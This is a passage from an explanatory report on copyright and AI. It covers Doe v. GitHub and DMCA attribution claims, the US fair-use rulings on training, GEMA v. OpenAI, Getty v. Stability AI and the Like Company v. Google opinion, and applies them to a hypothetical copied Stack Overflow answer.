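Models can also supply answers. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange. Those selected were at least two years old, popular and judged difficult. Other models screened each proposed answer before experts checked it. The best model in 2025 passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and experts confirmed some of those answers as correct. Where a site's rules allow it, the researchers may paraphrase a confirmed answer and post it under the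 original question. This would help the person who asked, although it would not reward the people whose earlier answers trained the model.

Creative Commons is working on a contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, as part of its CC Signals project. Because the duties would come from the contract, they could apply even where copyright allows training. One component, SourceConnection, is meant to make the sources behind AI systems more visible. Hollich says it is needed because developers generally cannot trace a reply to individual works in the training data. Public testing is due in early 2027. If Stack Overflow adopted such a contract, users might learn that a model had drawn on its archive, but probably not that Ana had written the answer.

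## Doe v. GitHub and attribution under United States law

A contributor whose answer appears in a chatbot's reply without credit could sue for copyright infringement. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub*, the main American case about AI tools that repeat code without naming its authors, instead relied on a law against removing authors' names and licence terms from copyrighted works. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that claim on 16 September 2026. Claims for breach of the code's licences remain.

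### What section 1202(b) prohibits

Section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects *copyright management information*, which includes a work's title, its author's name and the terms for using it. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the two prohibitions at issue in the case. The first is on intentionally removing or altering the information, and the second is on distributing copies of a work while knowing that the information has been removed or altered without the copyright owner's permission. Under both, the defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

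For programmers, a DMCA claim has practical advantages over an ordinary infringement claim. American authors must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few people register their code. A DMCA claim needs no registration, and the statute sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. In their *Second Amended Complaint* (2024), the programmers also argued that fair use is a defence only to infringement, so GitHub could not rely on it against their DMCA and contract claims.

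The damages can add up quickly. The programmers supposed that 1% of Copilot's 1.2 million users in June 2022 had received licensed code once. They counted three violations each time, for the missing credit, copyright notice and licence. At the minimum rate, that comes to

$$1{,}200{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 3 \times \$2{,}500 = \$90 \text{ million}$$

### The programmers' evidence

Two programmers filed the case in November 2022 under the name J. Doe, according to the law firm Skadden (2023), and three more joined later. They sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, whose Codex model powered Copilot at the time. They had published code on GitHub under licences that require anyone who copies it to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. They alleged that Copilot and Codex reproduced such code without any of these.

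The plaintiffs' clearest example used code that someone else had written. They gave Codex the first line of a JavaScript function called `isEven`, and it wrote a function that keeps subtracting two until it reaches 0 or 1. It then added three test lines with the expected results as comments, except that the last comment was just two question marks. The textbook *Eloquent JavaScript* has almost the same function in its solutions, and its exercise has the same three tests, with question marks where the reader should fill in the answer. A programmer writing new tests would have no reason to include the question marks, so they are good evidence of memorisation.

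The other examples are weaker. Copilot completed `isEven` with one line that checks the remainder after division by two. The programmers traced this line to an online tutorial, but almost anyone would write it. Copilot's 11-line test for prime numbers matched a textbook exactly, but it was the obvious beginner's solution.

In 2023, Judge Jon Tigar let the DMCA and contract claims proceed, but he ruled out damages because none of the programmers had shown Copilot reproducing their own code. The programmers then prompted Copilot with the opening lines of their files, which amounts to an extraction test. For one plaintiff's function, the output matched the original except for differences in wording that the plaintiffs called "cosmetic".

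The defendants argued that the programmers had manufactured their own injury. Tigar disagreed, citing a Supreme Court case that allowed "testers", people who had posed as home-seekers to expose discrimination, to sue over what they found. Three of the five programmers could therefore seek damages.

### The identical-copy rule

The new examples removed one obstacle for the programmers but created another. The programmers had said that Copilot often reproduced code verbatim but more often produced a modified version, and the defendants argued that section 1202(b) covers only identical copies. In January 2024, the Northern District of California agreed, following earlier decisions by other trial courts. The judge dismissed the DMCA claim but allowed the programmers to amend it. He also dismissed several state-law claims, including negligence and unjust enrichment, because federal copyright law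 already covers the rights they were meant to protect.

In their amended complaint, the programmers argued that GitHub would not need a filter for suggestions that match public code unless Copilot could produce exact copies. They also cited the study by Carlini and co-authors showing that larger models memorise more. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), issued in June, rejected both arguments. The judge found that the filter's existence did not make an identical copy of the plaintiffs' own code any more likely. The study had not tested their code, and it reported that Copilot rarely repeats memorised code unless the prompt contains a long excerpt closely resembling the training data. He dismissed the DMCA claim for good, but the contract claims survived, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims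 for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reported.

The identical-copy rule is easy to apply, but renaming one variable in an otherwise exact copy would defeat a claim, even if a reader could see at once where the code came from.

The result also depends on what counts as the whole work. The programmers alleged that Copilot had reproduced one of their software tests word for word, but the test was only part of a longer set of code. A Stack Overflow answer is short and stands alone, so a model could more easily reproduce all of it.

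### The arguments on appeal

On 27 September 2024, Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal on the identical-copy question before the rest of the case was decided, as Sinatra (2024) explained in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. By the following year, according to the programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), GitHub and OpenAI no longer defended the strict rule. They accepted that a copy need not be completely identical and that superficial changes do not automatically prevent liability, but they treated a lack of identity as strong evidence that nobody had removed anything.

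The programmers replied that the defendants had plainly removed names and licences from the files they copied, either when preparing the training data or when Copilot generated its output. The programmers also argued that how Copilot worked was a factual question, and that it was too early to decide it against them.

Publishers and the Authors Guild supported the programmers. According to STM, an association of academic publishers, they argued that the identical-copy rule conflicts with the statute's wording and purpose and with international copyright treaties. They added that text is especially vulnerable because it is easy to alter.

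Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Public Knowledge, took the other side. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) pointed out that the statute refers to "works" and "copies of works" and does not mention similar excerpts or adaptations. They argued that information can be removed only from something that already exists, and that Congress did not create a general right to be credited. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work to be widely read, likewise argued that the section covers exact copies or large excerpts but not new adaptations.

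EFF and Public Knowledge also listed lawful uses that a broader reading might put at risk. Search engines show small copies of pictures without the photographers' names, and a company that takes apart a game cartridge to make compatible games removes the copyright notice. The groups conceded that courts could still protect such uses, because the statute exempts removal that the law authorises. Their stronger point was that getting such a ruling is expensive, and that fixed damages and the lack of a registration requirement can scare people into paying to settle even weak claims.

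The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Doe v. Github* (2026) warns that if every output resembling existing code could lead to a DMCA claim, the potential liability would greatly suppress the development and use of AI. The association represents technology companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its prediction also assumes that resemblance alone would be enough, but the programmers would still have had to prove what the defendants knew.

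### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

At the hearing in February 2026, Judge Eric Miller told the programmers' lawyer that they needed to show a realistic possibility of Copilot reproducing their code without credit, according to Courthouse News. The court decided in September that they had done so by plausibly alleging a substantial risk of injury, which gave them standing, the right to bring the claim in a federal court.

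The programmers lost because the court found that Copilot had not removed attribution information. As Miller explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), the programmers themselves described Copilot as a model that predicts likely code from statistical patterns. Such a model creates "new works that never contained that information" rather than copying a file and deleting the author's name.

The court read section 1202(b) as prohibiting the removal of an author's name, not as requiring anyone to add one. Someone who copies a file and deletes the author's name before posting it has removed the name, but someone who types memorised code into an empty file has not, because the new file never contained it. The distinction seems artificial to the programmers because the author gets no credit either way. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a *Stanford Law Review* note, gives the section a broader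 reading, describing it as requiring copyright management information to be copied along with the work.

The way models continue a prompt partly supports the court. Licences usually appear at the top of a file, so a model that continues from a function in the middle starts after the place where the licence would be. The programmers' lawyer told the court that the defendants had trained the models to ignore or remove the information. But an early version of Copilot wrote out the GNU General Public License in an empty file, so it had evidently not learned to leave licences out altogether.

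The ruling also makes it less important whether two texts are identical. According to CCIA, the court recognised that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A claim over a near-identical copy is therefore possible if other facts show that someone took an existing copy and deleted the name, but even an exact match may not be enough if the only explanation offered is that a model predicted the text. That could change if a court decided that a model's parameters contain a copy, a question European courts have had to consider.

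In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) of the EFF welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers, but it is a loss for programmers who want credit for their work.

### Removal during training

The court did not decide whether preparing training data can break the law, because the programmers had forfeited that argument by not properly raising it in time. According to *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, a report by the news service Law360, they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

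This is probably the more important question for Stack Overflow contributors. The Pile, for example, omits the author names from its Stack Exchange posts. A contributor could argue that this removed the names from existing copies, without having to show how a model generates its replies. The Pile's builders might answer that they removed nothing, because the data dump keeps names in a separate file that they chose not to use. They would also deny having any reason to expect infringement.

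Fair use is another obstacle for the programmers. According to a passage that EFF and Public Knowledge quote from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training on books, a California judge ruled that Congress would not have excused fair users from infringement claims only to make them liable under the DMCA for removing a notice. On this view, if training on Stack Overflow is fair use, removing the names for training is lawful too. This contradicts the programmers' argument that fair use is no defence to a DMCA claim.

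Claims about the removal of copyright management information have had mixed results in other cases. In December 2025, a New York judge let plaintiffs proceed with claims that OpenAI had intentionally removed this information, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts only in nine western states and two Pacific territories. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that in 2026 a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training, but let the artist amend it.

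### What remains of the case

Two contract claims remain before the trial court. In one, the programmers accuse all the defendants of breaking open-source licences, and in the other they accuse only GitHub of selling licensed code. The programmers have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling, or longer if they first asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear it.

On 17 September, Anthropic cited the decision in its defence in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers accuse the company of copying the lyrics of 499 songs in training and in Claude's output. Their claims include one under the DMCA. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) records that the judge was due to hear both sides on 21 October. The hearing was also to cover fair use. Anthropic argues that the judge should consider training separately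 from output on that question.

### Fair-use rulings on training

Fair use lets people copy protected material without permission in some circumstances. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. A *transformative* use, meaning one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify.

The first American ruling on AI training data, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions, to build a rival legal search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled on 11 February 2025 that this was not fair use, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The tool did not generate text or show users the headnotes, but Bibas objected to copying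 them to build a competing product. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, so the ruling's weight depends on the outcome there.

Two California judges sided with developers in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors who sued had not alleged that the model's replies copied their work, so Alsup did not have to decide whether such copying would be fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

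In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found that training on books was fair use, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that authors with better evidence might win. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors have since asked him for permission to appeal, pointing to conflicting rulings on the question.

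In testimony to the US Senate, Lee (2025) argued that both judges were right to call training highly transformative. That view would help a developer that trained on Stack Overflow. But an assistant that answers programming questions also competes with Stack Overflow, much as Ross competed with Thomson Reuters, and the site has lost most of its new questions since 2022. A contributor would have trouble showing that this harmed the market for their own answers, because they gave them away for free.

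### A copied 15-line answer

Suppose that someone asks on Stack Overflow how to clean up a guest list, and Ana, an American contributor, posts this answer:

```python
def merge_guests(lines):
    """One party, many spellings of each guest."""
    best = {}
    for line in lines:
        name = " ".join(line.split())
        if not name:
            continue  # somebody leaned on the Enter key
        key = name.casefold()
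        # A name with capitals beats one without
        if key not in best or name != key:
            best[key] = name
    return list(best.values())
guests = ["ana ruiz", "Ana  Ruiz", "", "BEN", "ben"]
# Two people, not four
print(merge_guests(guests))
```

Years later, a chatbot gives another user all 15 lines without mentioning Ana or the licence.

#### What Ana's copyright covers

Copyright requires only a little creativity, and Ana's answer probably has enough. Short works can also be protected. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found that Google had infringed by copying a nine-line function, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2014.

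Anyone may still use much of the answer, including the method of merging names by ignoring capitals and extra spaces. Under the *merger doctrine*, copyright also does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only one or very few ways. Splitting a line and joining it with single spaces is the standard way to tidy spacing in Python, and `casefold` is the built-in tool for ignoring capitals, so a court would probably disregard those lines.

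That leaves the example, the comments, and perhaps the way Ana arranged the code. The joke about the Enter key is the most clearly original part, although it doesn't affect how the program runs.

#### Copying and similarity

Ana would also have to prove that the chatbot's text came from hers. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025) that independent creation does not infringe copyright, however similar the result. The Enter-key joke makes independent creation very unlikely. The model may have learned the code from a repository where another programmer had pasted it, but that would still count as copying from Ana.

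The next test is whether the protected parts of the two texts are *substantially similar*. Because the chatbot repeated all 15 lines, they almost certainly are. If it had kept the logic but renamed the variables and written new comments, little protected material would be left to compare, though a test for functional memorisation might still flag the code.

The law is less settled for cases in between. The Ninth Circuit has long used an "intrinsic test", which relies on an ordinary person's overall impression. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) reports that two judges criticised the test in separate opinions in a case about a tattoo based on a photograph of Miles Davis. The court has since thrown out the ruling in that case and agreed to rehear it before a larger panel, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing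 In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*.

#### Fair use of the reply

A ruling that training is fair use would not automatically excuse the chatbot's reply. The chatbot took Ana's whole program and used it for the same purpose as she did, to show someone how to clean up a list, and both facts count against fair use.

The nature of the work helps the developer, because courts give functional code less protection than fiction. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that it was fair use for Google to copy about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code so that programmers could use familiar commands on a new platform. But Google used the code for a new purpose, which is hard to find in Ana's case. Market harm is difficult to predict, because the reply could replace a visit to her answer, but she earned nothing from visits.

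The developer might also argue that the user did the copying. Anthropic makes a similar argument about song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*. The argument seems weaker when the user asked an ordinary question and did not know that Ana's answer existed.

#### The missing credit

The DMCA would be unlikely to help Ana in California after *Doe v. GitHub*. Her name is missing from the reply, but that does not show that anyone removed it. She would have a better argument if the chatbot had opened her page during a web search and then repeated the code without her name, because the software would have started from a copy that identified her. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not clearly settle that situation.

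If the reply would otherwise infringe, the developer could use her CC BY-SA licence as a defence, but only if it had met the licence's conditions, including credit. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that breaking such conditions in an open-source licence can amount to infringement.

Ana could also try a contract claim like the one still pending against GitHub and OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the licences' credit requirements are conditions, so authors could sue for infringement but not for breach of contract. The Northern District of California declined to dismiss the contract claim, without deciding its merits. The claim concerns eleven licences that GitHub suggests to its users, so a ruling would apply to CC BY-SA only by analogy. A developer that relies on fair use would also deny that it accepted Ana's licence.

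Infringement is probably Ana's best claim, but it might not be worth bringing. She would have to register her answer before suing. Unless she had registered it before the copying began, or within three months of posting it, she could recover only her actual losses and any profits the developer made from the copying. For one free answer, both would be close to zero.

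## GEMA v. OpenAI, Like Company v. Google and European law

In Europe, Ana could sue without registering her answer. She could also argue that the model itself contains a copy of her text, a question no American court has decided. If the model does contain a copy, the developer may infringe by making or distributing it, even if no user ever sees the answer. A court in Munich accepted this argument for song lyrics in November 2025, a week after the High Court in London rejected it for photographs. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, now has its first case on generative AI, but that case mainly concerns replies that a chatbot builds from web pages it has just retrieved.

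### Song lyrics in a model's parameters

GEMA, which collects royalties in Germany for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

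Memorisation was easier to prove in GEMA v. OpenAI than it would be for most forum answers. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reported that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The judges compared the lyrics with the output and ruled out coincidence because the texts were so long and complex. They did not need a reference model, but a claim over a three-line Python function probably would.

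OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as numbers spread across the model, because EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form" and a simple request turned the lyrics back into words. They found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*. OpenAI has since replaced both models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

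OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and the simple prompts contributed little to the output, as Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains. Someone who asks a chatbot how to clean up a guest list contributes even less to a copy of Ana's answer, because GEMA's prompts named the song.

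OpenAI's remaining defence was the exception for *text and data mining*. The EU has no general fair-use rule, but a 2019 directive requires member states to let people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis to find information such as patterns and trends. The exception covers computer programs as well as prose. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court found that the exception allowed OpenAI to copy lyrics into a training dataset but did not extend to training the model. The judges reasoned that a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics has stored them, which goes beyond analysing them.

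In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court treated an unintended side effect of training as copying. He reads the ruling to mean that the possibility of reconstructing a work from the parameters is enough for infringement, and argues that this defeats the purpose of the exception. A developer cannot easily tell in advance which training texts a model will memorise.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and held it liable for damages. GEMA lost one claim, that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. That does not necessarily rule out a claim for missing credit, because German copyright law separately gives authors a right to be named. In the United States, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit found no removal of credit in Copilot's output.

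The ruling in GEMA v. OpenAI is not final. HLC lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The lower court saw no need to refer questions to the Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), but the appeal judges could still do so.

The same Munich judges have since gone further in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. They prohibited Suno from offering a model that had memorised GEMA's songs. They also applied American copyright law to training in the United States and rejected the fair use defence, as Conventus Law reports. However, they based their authority over that training on a rule for collecting societies, so an individual author like Ana could not count on the same result.

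### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that this took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy", an article that nobody may import into the country without permission.

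Stability AI accepted that its training dataset had included pictures with Getty's watermark. According to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI*, its two defences were that a model is not a tangible object and so cannot be an "article", and that the model's parameters do not contain the pictures and cannot reproduce them.

On 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that an article could be intangible but held that it must itself be a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. The claim failed because Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored any of Getty's works, even though Stability AI may have copied the pictures while developing it. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the first-instance decision was open to appeal.

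The English and German rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different facts. In the Munich case, the model produced lyrics on request, while the London court found that the model contained no pictures. A photographer who could make a model reproduce a particular photograph might get a different ruling in London. But the courts do seem to disagree about what storage means. The London court gave weight to how a model works internally, while the Munich court focused mainly on its output. Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* predicts that an international consensus will take years.

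### Whether a probability is a copy

A language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero. It therefore gives some probability to every possible text, including articles that nobody has written yet. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a model that had learned nothing would have a chance of producing any given passage of 50 tokens:

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{50} = 10^{-250}$$

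A court has to decide how likely a language model must be to produce a text before the model counts as holding a copy of it. Any possibility at all cannot be enough, because every language model could produce texts that have not been written yet.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, think American courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract", but they call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. The US Copyright Office has taken the broader view that anything contained in a model's parameters is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case for this. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but was not working for any client as of July 2026.

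On their test, the German lyrics were copies, since anyone could get them by asking. By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages that it would produce with a probability of only about $10^{-27}$ on each attempt. At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take about 32 billion years on average. Researchers can show that the model was trained on such a passage, but calling it a copy would serve no practical purpose.

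Ana's answer could fall between the two. Suppose it has 150 tokens and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Random sampling would produce the whole answer about once in seven million attempts, but greedy decoding would produce it every time. The same parameters would contain a copy under one setting and arguably not under the other, so a rule based on what the model contains would be awkward to apply.

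A court could avoid this by asking what people with access to the model can readily do. Anyone who downloads a published model can choose the setting that recovers the most text, while users of a commercial chatbot must accept the company's settings and any output filter. Developers who publish their models would therefore carry more of the risk, as with CC BY-SA.

A high probability is not enough either, because a good model also assigns a high probability to standard lines such as the `dict.fromkeys` call. A better test would require that the text is easy to extract and that the model would have been far less likely to produce it without training on it. Cooper and colleagues use nearly the same two conditions to decide whether a passage is extractable. The lyrics in the Munich case probably met both, so Wyczik's "mere possibility" describes a broader rule than the facts required.

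If a model contains a copy of a work, its developer made a copy by creating the model, and a company that downloads the model to its own server makes another. Lemley and Cooper note that this would be true even if the model never generated the text, although in the United States fair use might excuse the copying.

### Szpunar's view of training

*Like Company v. Google* arose from a Hungarian news site's report in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, although a pool of that size would hold 1,875. The article mentioned no pool (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

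Like Company, which runs the site, sued Google in Hungary. It relies on the *press publishers' right*, which the 2019 directive created to give news publishers control over how online services use their publications. The company does not claim copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's replies.

An advocate general advises the Court of Justice before it decides, but the judges are free to disagree. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, recommends that the Court refuse to answer the two training questions because they are hypothetical. Nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. Szpunar still gives his views on training, but warns that some are provisional.

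Szpunar's main conclusion is that the text-and-data-mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. He accepts that training involves copying, but he interprets the exception broadly enough to cover it. He also concludes that the "three-step test" does not call for a narrower reading. That test limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner.

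Szpunar's economic assumptions matter most here. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 points in the opinion that contain claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce publishers' income from it, but he also expects individual licences to be costly to negotiate. The cost argument is plausible for an archive with tens of millions of answers by separate authors, but it has less force where the authors have already given everyone a free licence.

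According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, get around technical protection, or use works whose owners have opted out.

Szpunar is more favourable to developers than the Munich court, which refused to apply the exception to training. The two positions can be reconciled. If a developer trains on a thousand answers and the model memorises three, the exception could cover the training without allowing the developer to keep and distribute those three. Szpunar discusses the trained model separately from its training, but this discussion is also in the hypothetical part of his opinion. Even if the Court of Justice follows all his recommendations, it will not decide whether a model's parameters can be a copy.

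### Replies built from retrieved articles

Szpunar wants the court to concentrate on the other two questions, which concern a chatbot that searches the web and writes its reply using the articles it finds. He considers this an online use, so the publishers' right applies. But the right protects only an article's form of expression, not the facts in it.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a reply can therefore infringe if either the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or the reply reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. A paraphrase can meet the second condition if it stays close enough to the article.

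If an article's expression is systematically recognisable in replies to relevant questions, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public, which is a separate infringement. The company behind the chatbot is liable if such use is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this use. Szpunar rejects this because the software that collects pages for Google's chatbot also collects them for its search engine. A publisher that blocked the software might become harder to find in search results, so leaving a site open is not evidence of consent.

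The dolphin article is a poor test of these questions because most of the details in the reply were made up, so it reproduced little of the article's expression. Szpunar thinks the reply probably did not infringe. Like Company could therefore lose in Hungary even if the Court of Justice adopts his rules.

The judges have begun to deliberate. As of 4 November 2026 they had set no date for a ruling, according to Cornelißen, and the case was still pending when Schrepel wrote on 16 November.

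### Copyright in a forum answer

The press publishers' right does not cover Stack Overflow. The directive defines a press publication as a collection of mainly journalistic writing that a service provider publishes under its own editorial responsibility. Stack Overflow's users decide what to write, and their answers to programming questions are not journalism.

Contributors have to rely on their own copyright, which may protect the very short extracts that the publishers' right excludes. The Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that copyright can protect even eleven words if they express the author's own intellectual creation. Ana's joke about the Enter key might qualify, but her method of merging names would not, because neither European nor American copyright law protects a program's function.

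The distinction between facts and expression also applies well to a chatbot that retrieves Ana's page. The chatbot may explain her method in its own words, but it would need a defence for repeating her 15 lines. The text-and-data-mining exception would be a weak defence, since showing a program to a user is not analysis. Her CC BY-SA licence would be a much stronger one, provided the reply credited her.

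Szpunar also asks whether the reply makes it unnecessary to read the original article, because the publishers' right protects an investment in producing news. This part of his test fits copyright less well, since an author does not have to show that anyone skipped the original. A chatbot that copied Ana's comments but left out the rest of her answer might infringe her copyright even if the user still had to visit Stack Overflow to make the program work.

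Ana would find it harder than GEMA did to show that a model's parameters contain her answer. GEMA could ask for each song by its title, and OpenAI did not deny training on the lyrics. Few forum answers have a name that a user would type, so Ana would probably have to prompt the model with the opening lines of her answer, as the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* did with their files.

### Opting out on someone else's website

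The 2019 directive lets copyright owners opt out of text and data mining, except when research organisations and cultural institutions do it for scientific research. Online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts the usual method, a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. He also accepts Google-Extended, a control that Google offers site owners. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current software can reliably interpret it.

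Whoever runs the website controls most of these tools. Ana owns the copyright in her answer, but only Stack Overflow, which has just a licence to it, can edit the site's robots.txt. If Stack Overflow blocks training, a model developer could object that the wrong party opted out. Stack Overflow might reply that it was acting for its contributors, but its terms would have to give it that authority.

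If Ana wants to opt out and Stack Overflow does not, she could add a sentence to her answer forbidding text and data mining. That sentence would stay with the text in the data dump and in complete copies on other sites, which Stack Overflow's robots.txt does not control. But a developer would have to look for such sentences in millions of posts. Other users could also edit the sentence out, and someone who pastes only the code into a repository would leave it behind.

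OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training, but Cornelißen points out that the signal will not stop chatbots from retrieving pages to answer questions. A site that also blocks retrieval risks losing visitors from search engines. Schrepel considers this risk the main weakness in Szpunar's claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position. Stack Overflow faces the same risk, and it has far fewer new questions to attract readers than it once had.

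Checking whether a developer obeyed is also difficult. Szpunar refers to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary might show that a developer collected pages from Stack Overflow, but is unlikely to identify one person's answer.

Even a valid opt-out would probably change little for Ana. It stops the developer from relying on the text-and-data-mining exception, but her CC BY-SA licence still permits private training. Opting out is more useful to authors who have not published their work under an open licence.
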